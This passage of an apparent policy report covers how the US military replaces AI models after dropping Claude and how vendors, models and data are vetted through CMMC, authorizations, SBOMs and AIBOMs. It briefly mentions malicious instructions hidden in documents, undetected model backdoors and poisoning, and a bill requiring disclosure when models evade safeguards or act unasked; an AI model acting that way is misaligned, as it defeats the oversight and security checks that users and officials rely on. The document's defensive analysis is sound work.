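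Removing a model also means finding everywhere it is used. After Trump's order, one civilian department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had no complete list of them. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced "a compliance crisis" because work produced with Anthropic's help was already in the products they sold to the government. A supplier might have used Claude to summarise documents inside a larger program without listing it as a component.

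### What needs testing again

Before the military approved a new Claude model, military staff and the cloud providers tested the model's security and gave it questions like those users would ask. They compared its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic did not supervise these tests. The Pentagon has not published equivalent results for the models that replaced Claude.

A replacement model can match the old model's score and still make different mistakes. In the invented spare-parts example, the original model identified the right part in 470 of 500 repair notes. If the replacement also gets 470 right but fails on a different 30, the score stays at 94 per cent, but 30 notes that used to produce the right order now produce a wrong one. Supply officers who had learned to double-check the old model's typical errors would be checking the wrong notes.

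The rest of the application needs testing too:

- Developers write instructions to suit a particular model, and another may interpret the same words differently.
- Other programs may expect answers in a fixed format. If the new model writes a date or a coordinate differently, a program further along may reject it or, worse, misread it.
- An agent with unchanged permissions may use them in new ways, for example by editing a record where the old one only suggested a change.
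- The new model has its own refusals and its own weaknesses to malicious instructions hidden in documents.
- Fine-tuning does not carry over. A vendor that trained the old model on its own data has to repeat the work, if the new supplier allows it.

On a shared platform, much of the work of switching models falls on companies that had no part in the dispute. A small vendor whose Maven application sent questions to Claude through Palantir's software would have had to rewrite its instructions and test them again, probably at its own expense and on a timetable set by others. Palantir could make the switch easier by giving every model the same interface, but that would standardise only how applications send questions, so the answers would still need checking.

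### What several suppliers solve and what they add

Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the quarrel with Anthropic. He pointed out that any single supplier might fall behind its rivals. Having several suppliers also gives the military a backup during an outage and more leverage in negotiations.

Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, whether through a dispute, a bankruptcy or a government order. With one supplier, the chance of losing every model is 5 per cent. With three independent suppliers, it falls to 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. But the chance of losing at least one rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, so the military would have to replace a model more often, though less urgently.

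Suppliers are not fully independent of one another. They may rent the same data centres, and a single new contract term could cause several to object at once. All the models on Maven also reach users through Palantir, so adding suppliers does not reduce dependence on the platform operator.

Backup models are useful only if someone keeps testing them. If a platform uses a language model for 12 functions and each supplier releases a new version every three months, testing takes 48 evaluations a year for one supplier and 144 for three. If an office tests only the model it uses every day, its contract with a second supplier does not give it a working backup.

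More suppliers also bring more software onto the network. If each runs its own service, more organisations may handle sensitive questions. Investigators can't trace an error unless they know which model and version produced the answer. Two models may give an analyst different answers about the same vehicle. The disagreement could be a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence if both models were trained on much the same public text.

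### How far one political case can be generalised

The dispute involved the president, a war and a company that had publicly criticised official policy. Most vendors will never face a similar dispute. The Pentagon, rather than Anthropic, ended the relationship, so the case is weak evidence of how often suppliers would withdraw a model. Nothing in the public record establishes that Anthropic tried to interfere with a model.

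The speed of the replacement may also be unusual, because the order came from the top of the department and other large companies already had general-purpose models to sell. A specialised model is harder to replace. If a small firm has spent years training one to recognise submarines from underwater sound, there may be no alternative to buy, and a competitor would need recordings that only the military or the first firm holds.

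The case shows more generally that vetting can miss a potential disagreement about permitted use. The restrictions had been in the usage policy all along, but the 18-month clearance process, cloud authorizations and repeated model tests did not reveal the problem because they were designed for other purposes. A reviewer who had compared the policy with the military's plans could have asked early on what would happen if the two conflicted.

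The Pentagon had begun to address part of this problem before the dispute. In August 2025 it published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI, according to *When Deft Hands Are Needed* in Business Law Today. The article says the department needs the right to modify such systems with or without the supplier's help. For a large language model, that right is of little use unless the military also has the weights, enough secure computers to train them and staff who know how to do it.

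## The security and vendor checks an integration requires

Before its removal, Claude had been through a security clearance of its maker, a cloud authorization and repeated tests of the model, each covering something different. US rules similarly divide the vetting of any vendor into checks on the company, its product, and the connection between the product and the platform. A vendor can pass most of these checks without anyone looking closely at its model or its data.

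### Checks on the company

The main check on a contractor's cybersecurity is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It covers the computers on which a company keeps government information, not the product it sells. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, a company that holds only routine contract information must meet 15 basic requirements and assess itself every year. A company that holds *controlled unclassified information*, which the law protects even though it is not secret, must meet 110 requirements and assess itself every three years. Both kinds of company must affirm every year that they still comply.

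The Pentagon had planned to require many contractors to pass an assessment by an outside firm from 10 November 2026, but it suspended that phase on 13 July. Contractors therefore still assess themselves, apart from some government-led assessments. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), officials must remove the outside assessments from existing contracts, but companies must still protect the data and report cyber incidents.

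Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that CMMC had hit small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard". *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than half of the about 1,100 responses to a public consultation supported the pause. Davies also objected that an assessment describes a company's security on one day, and said that "compliance doesn't equal security". The assessment firms asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors were following the rules, and Davies acknowledged that it still had to solve this.

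In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, who ran the same office before Davies, argued against loosening the standard. In late October the task force reviewing the programme outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Self-assessments go out of date just as outside assessments do, as Davies rightly says of the latter, and nobody else has checked them. For now, the suspension has lowered the cost of CMMC but has not made assessment continuous.

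The CMMC contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) excludes purchases that consist solely of off-the-shelf products, so a firm that sells the military an ordinary commercial application may not need CMMC.

A company that handles classified information also needs a facility clearance, for which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates who owns and manages the company and whether foreign interests could influence it. Separate laws ban particular suppliers. Since 2019, for example, federal agencies have not been allowed to buy certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies.

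### Checks on the product

An authorization to operate applies to the system as installed. Under the Pentagon's Risk Management Framework, officials decide how sensitive the system is and choose security controls to match, such as encryption and logging. An assessor tests whether the controls work, and the authorizing official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

In September 2025 the Department of War announced a successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It criticised the older framework for relying on "static checklists" and promised automated, continuous monitoring. The new construct's five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operations. A chart in the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches them to the old steps, with authorization in the onboard phase and monitoring in operations. So an official still makes the authorization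 decision, but should receive much more information afterwards.

Vendors may have to supply some of that information, according to Akin Gump's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* (2025). The changeover seems gradual, because the Department of War still listed the older framework's instruction in July 2026.

The Army had already begun simplifying its own process. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management Framework Modernization* (2025) calls for one assessor's report on each system instead of several, and moves risk decisions closer to the people who run the systems. It also removed the Army-wide deadline for putting systems under continuous monitoring. A few months later, the Pentagon made such monitoring central to its new construct.

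None of these frameworks was originally designed for AI. In 2024 the Pentagon's chief information security officer, David McKeown, described its first set of AI controls to Federal News Network as "a little bit more vague" than usual, "but it's a start". The Department of Defense's later *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* lists security priorities for the model and the infrastructure it runs on. Assessors can also use the *SAFEAI Full Report* from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The report has more than 30 pages of interview questions and answers. An assessor who uses this material will ask where a model came from, but it is unclear how many assessors use it.

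The Pentagon launched the Software Fast Track in 2025 to speed up authorization. As the Pentagon described the plan, a vendor supplies SBOMs and evidence from an outside assessor, and the government uses automated tools to decide faster. This process suits the forecaster's eighty code libraries much better than its model, because an ordinary SBOM has no field for training data.

### Checks on the connection

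A product's security also depends on where it runs. The Pentagon grades commercial cloud services by *impact level*. Level 2 is for public information, level 4 for controlled unclassified information, level 5 for more sensitive unclassified data and level 6 for data up to secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants each service a provisional authorization, and the official responsible for an application can rely on it instead of inspecting the data centre again. The authorization covers the servers but not what a vendor's program does on them.

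The authorization to operate covers the permissions an application receives and its links to other systems. The assessor depends on an accurate description of each connection. At Advana, 78 of 387 source systems lacked the required agreement, so an assessor would have had nothing to compare those connections with.

The table shows how much of this reaches models and data.

| Check | What it covers | Who performs it | Models and data |
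|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | The company's computers | The company itself, with some government checks | Only as files to protect |
| Facility clearance | Ownership, managers and foreign influence | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Not covered |
| Cloud impact level | The servers and how the provider runs them | Defense Information Systems Agency | Only where they are stored |
| Authorization to operate | The installed system and its connections | An assessor tests and the authorizing official decides | Covered if the assessor applies the AI guidance |
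| Software Fast Track | Code, components and development practices | Outside assessors and government tools | Mostly missed |
| Foreign-supplier bans | Who made the product | Contracting officials, relying largely on what vendors declare | Some model developers, but not data |

The shipping feed does worst because a supplier could unknowingly buy false position reports, and no check in the table requires anyone to compare its data with ships' actual positions.

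### What Congress has added and may add

Section 1532 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. It also restricts AI from other developers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Contractors need a waiver to use such AI to perform a Pentagon contract.

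Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such as model tampering and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Section 1513 requires security rules for companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon, and officials must build these rules on existing frameworks such as CMMC. That became harder in July, when the Pentagon put CMMC under review. Section 1533 creates a team to develop a common method for assessing models, with a deadline in 2027. Until then, offices may judge the same model differently.

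*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026. Companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to a model's weights, whether anyone has stolen or sabotaged them, and whether the model has evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would also have to confirm every 90 days that this information was still accurate, and report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours.

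This would fill a gap, because no existing check requires a model supplier to report how its model has misbehaved elsewhere. But the information would come from the companies themselves, and their seven days to report a worrying behaviour would start only when they discovered that it was material, which leaves them some room to delay. The $100 million threshold would also exempt nearly all small vendors. Few stand-alone bills become law, so this one is most likely to pass as part of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027, which Congress would normally finish in December.

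### British and NATO practice

In 2023, the British Ministry of Defence replaced one-off accreditation with Secure by Design, which makes the senior official in charge of a programme responsible for its security risk for as long as the system is in use. Britain has moved in the opposite direction from the United States on supplier checks, introducing a Defence Cyber Certification in 2025 that relies on outside certification bodies. The ministry also has a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936.

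In NATO, a security accreditation authority must approve any system that handles the alliance's classified information. Each company gets its clearance from its own government, so a French firm and a Finnish firm on NATO's version of Maven may have gone through different national checks, and the alliance relies on both.

### What an SBOM and an AIBOM record

For each component, an SBOM usually lists a name, a version, a supplier, a hash and the other components it depends on. The forecaster's SBOM might show that the program uses a library for reading spreadsheets, which in turn uses another for unpacking compressed files. If someone finds a flaw in version 2.1 of the unpacking library, a search of the platform's SBOMs finds the forecaster even though its developers have never heard of that library.

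An AIBOM adds the model and its data to what an SBOM lists. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) describes how volunteers extended SPDX, one of the two main SBOM formats. More than 90 people took part over several years, considered 103 fields and kept 36. The fields for a model include its version, type, training details and known limitations. Those for a dataset include its origin, how it was collected and cleaned, and whether it contains sensitive information.

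To encourage use, the AI bill of materials (AIBOM) standard makes only five of its model fields and six of its dataset fields compulsory. A vendor can therefore supply a valid AIBOM that leaves out most of what an authorizing official would want to know, so a buyer has to state in the contract which optional fields it needs.

International guidance could help with this. TechInformed reports that G7 cybersecurity agencies have agreed on the contents of an SBOM for AI, which covers the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The guidance is voluntary, according to CyberMaterial's *CISA releases AI SBOM guidance*.

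### How a buyer verifies a signed record

Suppose the forecaster's firm delivers a container image, a file of model weights and a signed AIBOM. The Army's assessor can check them in four steps.

1. Obtain the firm's public key separately from the delivery, and use it to confirm that the firm signed this AIBOM and that nobody has changed it since.
2. Compute the hashes of the image and the weights and compare them with those in the AIBOM.
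3. Run a scanner that makes its own list of what is in the image, and compare the two lists.
4. Follow the AIBOM's links back to the base model and the training data, and repeat the hash check on each file that is available.

Somebody has to explain any difference found in step 3. A difference doesn't necessarily mean that the firm is hiding something, because programs that generate SBOMs often produce different results for the same software.

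Step 4 needs a record that connects the files. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) propose that the developer sign the training data, code, settings and weights, with each record pointing to the records it came from. If someone altered a repair note after the firm signed the dataset, the dataset's hash would no longer match the signed one. They also present this as a way to detect poisoning, but it works only if the data was poisoned after signing or if someone can compare it with an older, clean version. They acknowledge that "trusted" in their sense does not necessarily mean secure.

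Matching hashes do not show how a model was trained, so an assessor also has to rely partly on the firm's claim that it trained the weights on the data.

### Whether a list of components is any use

A common objection to bills of materials is that they list components without showing that those components are safe. An SBOM lists an attacker's library in the same way as a legitimate one, and an AIBOM can accurately describe a model that has a backdoor.

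Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory reached much the same conclusion after designing and testing a detailed AI bill of materials (AIBOM) with ten categories of information. Many entries depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to repeat for many models. When they tried it on the laboratory's own AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models, they found that the publisher had never released the information needed to answer many of the questions. The completed form also did not show how the listed parts might combine to create a weakness.

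The team responded by attaching a test to each entry where possible. In a third pilot, they used a compressed version of an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. The software refused to load an unsafe file format instead of asking whether the format was safe, and it computed a new hash instead of accepting the stated one. Each of the framework's 41 fields should lead to evidence that a machine can check. This approach is convincing for file formats and hashes, but less so for backdoors, which a clean test result does not rule out. The team tried the complete method on only one model, and the method does not cover the applications or data feeds around a model.

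A list of components can also help operators trace known flaws without any of these tests. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically generated AIBOMs for 17 data-analysis workflows with 6,520 components and matched the components against public lists of flaws. About 96 per cent of the matches were correct, and the system found about 91 per cent of the flaws it should have found. It missed flaws mostly because components were undocumented or version numbers were unclear.

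Automation also cut the time an analyst spent on each validation from 110 minutes to 41. When the team used the records to rebuild the software at other sites, the result matched by 98.7 per cent. That figure covers the software around the model, not retraining of the model itself.

These trials support a limited claim. The main test case was a program that predicts cancer outcomes, which is much simpler than a language model, and it was tested in a controlled environment. Flaw detection was compared with that of other scanners, which use similar public lists, so a flaw missing from those lists would not have counted as a miss. The results give platform operators good reason to demand machine-readable AIBOMs, but not to relax the other checks.

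### A worked assessment of the spare-parts forecaster

The table sets out what a sufficient assessment of the invented forecaster would ask.

| Subject and question | Evidence to request | Result that should stop approval | Still unknown after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership and staff access:** who controls the firm, and who can change the product? | Ownership records, a list of everyone with release keys or administrator accounts, and proof behind the CMMC affirmation | A hidden owner tied to a banned country, or an administrator account that several people share | Whether a trusted employee will turn hostile or lose a password |
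| **Code:** what is in the image? | A signed SBOM, the build record and the assessor's own scan | A component the firm can't explain, or a flaw under active attack with no fix or workaround | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
| **Model lineage:** what did the firm start from, and what did it change? | An AIBOM covering every earlier model, the fine-tuning notes and the weights themselves | A banned developer, or a step in the history that nobody can account for | Backdoors that scanners miss, and what was in the base model's training data |
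| **Data:** who observed each ship, and when? | Names of the original sources, observation times and a sample to compare with port records | No observation times, or a supplier that won't disclose its sources even in confidence | Errors shared by the feed and the port records |
| **Permissions:** what can the forecaster read and write? | The registered record types, and a test that tries to exceed them | Any successful request outside the approved list | Misuse of records it is allowed to read |
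| **Updates:** who can change what runs? | Signed releases, a list of changes and a rehearsed return to the previous version | The firm can change the product without government approval | Whether an intruder has taken over the firm's release process |
| **Monitoring:** would anyone notice misuse? | Logs of every read, write and model version, plus a planted test incident | The planted incident leaves no trace | Plausible errors that set off no alarm |
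| **Exit:** can the Army manage without the firm? | Data in an open format, the right to keep using the installed version and a trial removal | Nobody can list what depends on the forecaster | Whether a replacement would be as good |

In one possible outcome, the firm affirms that it meets all 110 CMMC requirements, as it must because the mechanics' notes are controlled unclassified information. The firm was unsure of this at first because the Army had not marked the notes. This complication is realistic, since contractors told the Pentagon that it marked such information inconsistently, Harper reports. The assessor asks for proof of ten requirements chosen at random. If the firm failed 11 of the 110, the sample would include at least one failure about two-thirds of the time.

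The SBOM lists 80 libraries, but the assessor's scan finds 83. The extra three are left over from the firm's build tools, and one has a known flaw. The firm removes them and rebuilds the image. The fix takes an afternoon, and the discrepancy wouldn't justify a refusal.

The model is a more serious problem. The AIBOM lists a base model by an American hobbyist, and the hobbyist's web page describes it as a merger of two other models, one of them from DeepSeek. Lawyers could argue over whether the merged model still counts as DeepSeek's, but the assessor stops the approval anyway because neither the firm nor the hobbyist can account for the other model. The firm chooses a base model with a documented history and repeats the fine-tuning, which delays the project by a month.

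The new model identifies the right part in 465 of the 500 test notes, compared with 470 for the old one. In a test of this size, a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. When the evaluators break the results down by vehicle, they find that the model gets only 12 of 25 notes right for a rarely used recovery truck. The truck is so rare that these errors barely affect the overall score. The Army accepts the model for every other vehicle and scans the weights for backdoors, finding none.

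The assessor compares 200 past arrival dates from the feed with port records and finds that 12 are wrong by more than a day. Nine of these come from one port, where the supplier had lost contact for a week and kept repeating its last report. The connector had discarded the observation times, so the forecaster treated the old reports as new. The firm restores the times and makes the program warn users about any report more than 48 hours old.

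To test the permissions, evaluators log in as a user who may see only stock levels and make 300 requests for other records, none of which succeeds. If the requests were a random sample, as many as 1 per cent of all such requests could still succeed. But permission faults are rarely random, so the evaluators concentrate on likely mistakes, such as a request for "organizations" that also returns military units.

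The contract then has to preserve what the assessment established. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* lists suitable terms, including limits on using a customer's data for training, a right to audit the supplier and a plan for keeping the service running. In this example, the Army also needs a term requiring the shipping supplier to announce any change in its own sources. The dispute over Claude suggests also asking every vendor whether its usage policy forbids anything the military plans to do.

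An assessment like this might take a small team several weeks. That seems reasonable for a tool that influences orders across the Army, but it would be excessive for one that only displays weather on a map. The official can scale the work to what the product can read and change.

### When to assess a product again

An approval applies to a particular product used in a particular way. For the forecaster, these changes should lead to a new review of the affected part:

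- The firm changes the base model, fine-tunes the model again or compresses it.
- The program gets permission to read or write another kind of record.
- The shipping supplier is replaced or starts buying its data from somebody else.
- The firm gets a new owner or moves its development to another country.
- The Army starts using the forecasts for a new purpose, especially if the program can order parts without a person's approval.
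- Someone breaks into the firm or one of its suppliers.

The fifth change is easy to miss because the software stays the same. A 94 per cent score may be good enough when a supply officer reads every request, but not when nobody does.

Automated checks can replace a full review for a routine fix to a code library. In a few hours, they can confirm the signature, compare the new SBOM with the old one, scan the differences and repeat the permission tests.

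Models are hard to fit into this arrangement because they change often, and a list of differences doesn't explain the changes. If a supplier releases a model every three months and authorization takes the 18 months that the Pentagon's AI chief mentioned, six newer versions will have appeared by the time the first is approved. The military then has to choose between an old model and an unapproved one. If it uses an outside model service, it may not have that choice unless the contract fixes the version.

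Continuous authorization is the Pentagon's intended solution. For a model, this could mean the official approves limits in advance instead of a single file. A new version could enter automatically if it had the same base model and permissions as the approved one and did nearly as well on a private set of test notes.

If the limit allows each version to score up to one point lower than the one before, a model that starts at 94 per cent could fall to 82 per cent after 12 releases without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one that the official originally approved prevents this. The test also has to be large enough to detect small losses. With 500 notes, a score of 94 per cent has a margin of error of about two points either way, so a one-point loss would usually go unnoticed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, evaluators would need more than 9,000 notes for each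 version, if they used a fresh sample every time.

Even a large test covers only what its designers thought of. Automatic approval of new versions is therefore safest for products whose mistakes are easy to reverse, such as a mistaken request for pumps that someone can cancel. For a model that labels targets, a person should probably still approve every new version.

### Who answers for a failure

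The authorizing official answers for the decision to accept a risk. The CDAO's self-assessment list for AI projects includes a question about who this official is, which suggests that project teams do not always know. But the official answers to superiors and does not bear the damage, and can fairly judge only reported risks.

The vendor is responsible for what it promised in its contract and what it declared to the government. According to NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a signed CMMC affirmation is a representation to the government, and its accuracy matters more now that fewer outsiders check it. A company that knowingly makes a false affirmation could face a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. But if the forecaster's firm followed its contract and its model still missed a shortage, that is an honest mistake, and the firm may owe nothing.

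The platform operator is responsible for the parts it runs, such as access control and logging, to the extent its contract says so. After the Minab strike, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, and an operator could say the same about a vendor's feed.

Suppose the forecaster recommends ordering 40 pumps when the Army needs 400, because the shipping feed wrongly showed a delivery about to arrive. The supplier had promised to pass on reports but did not guarantee their accuracy. The firm disclosed where the feed came from, the operator delivered it unchanged, and the official approved the product on the evidence available. Trucks are left without pumps even though each party did what was required.

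The best time to prevent this is before approval. The agreement can name one party that must check the age of the shipping data, one that must act on a warning, and one that can switch the feed off at night or at a weekend. The National Law Review reports that a draft AI security profile from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends including important suppliers in incident response plans. The military can't transfer all the risk through the agreement. A small firm may go bankrupt before it pays any compensation, and money would not replace the pumps in time.
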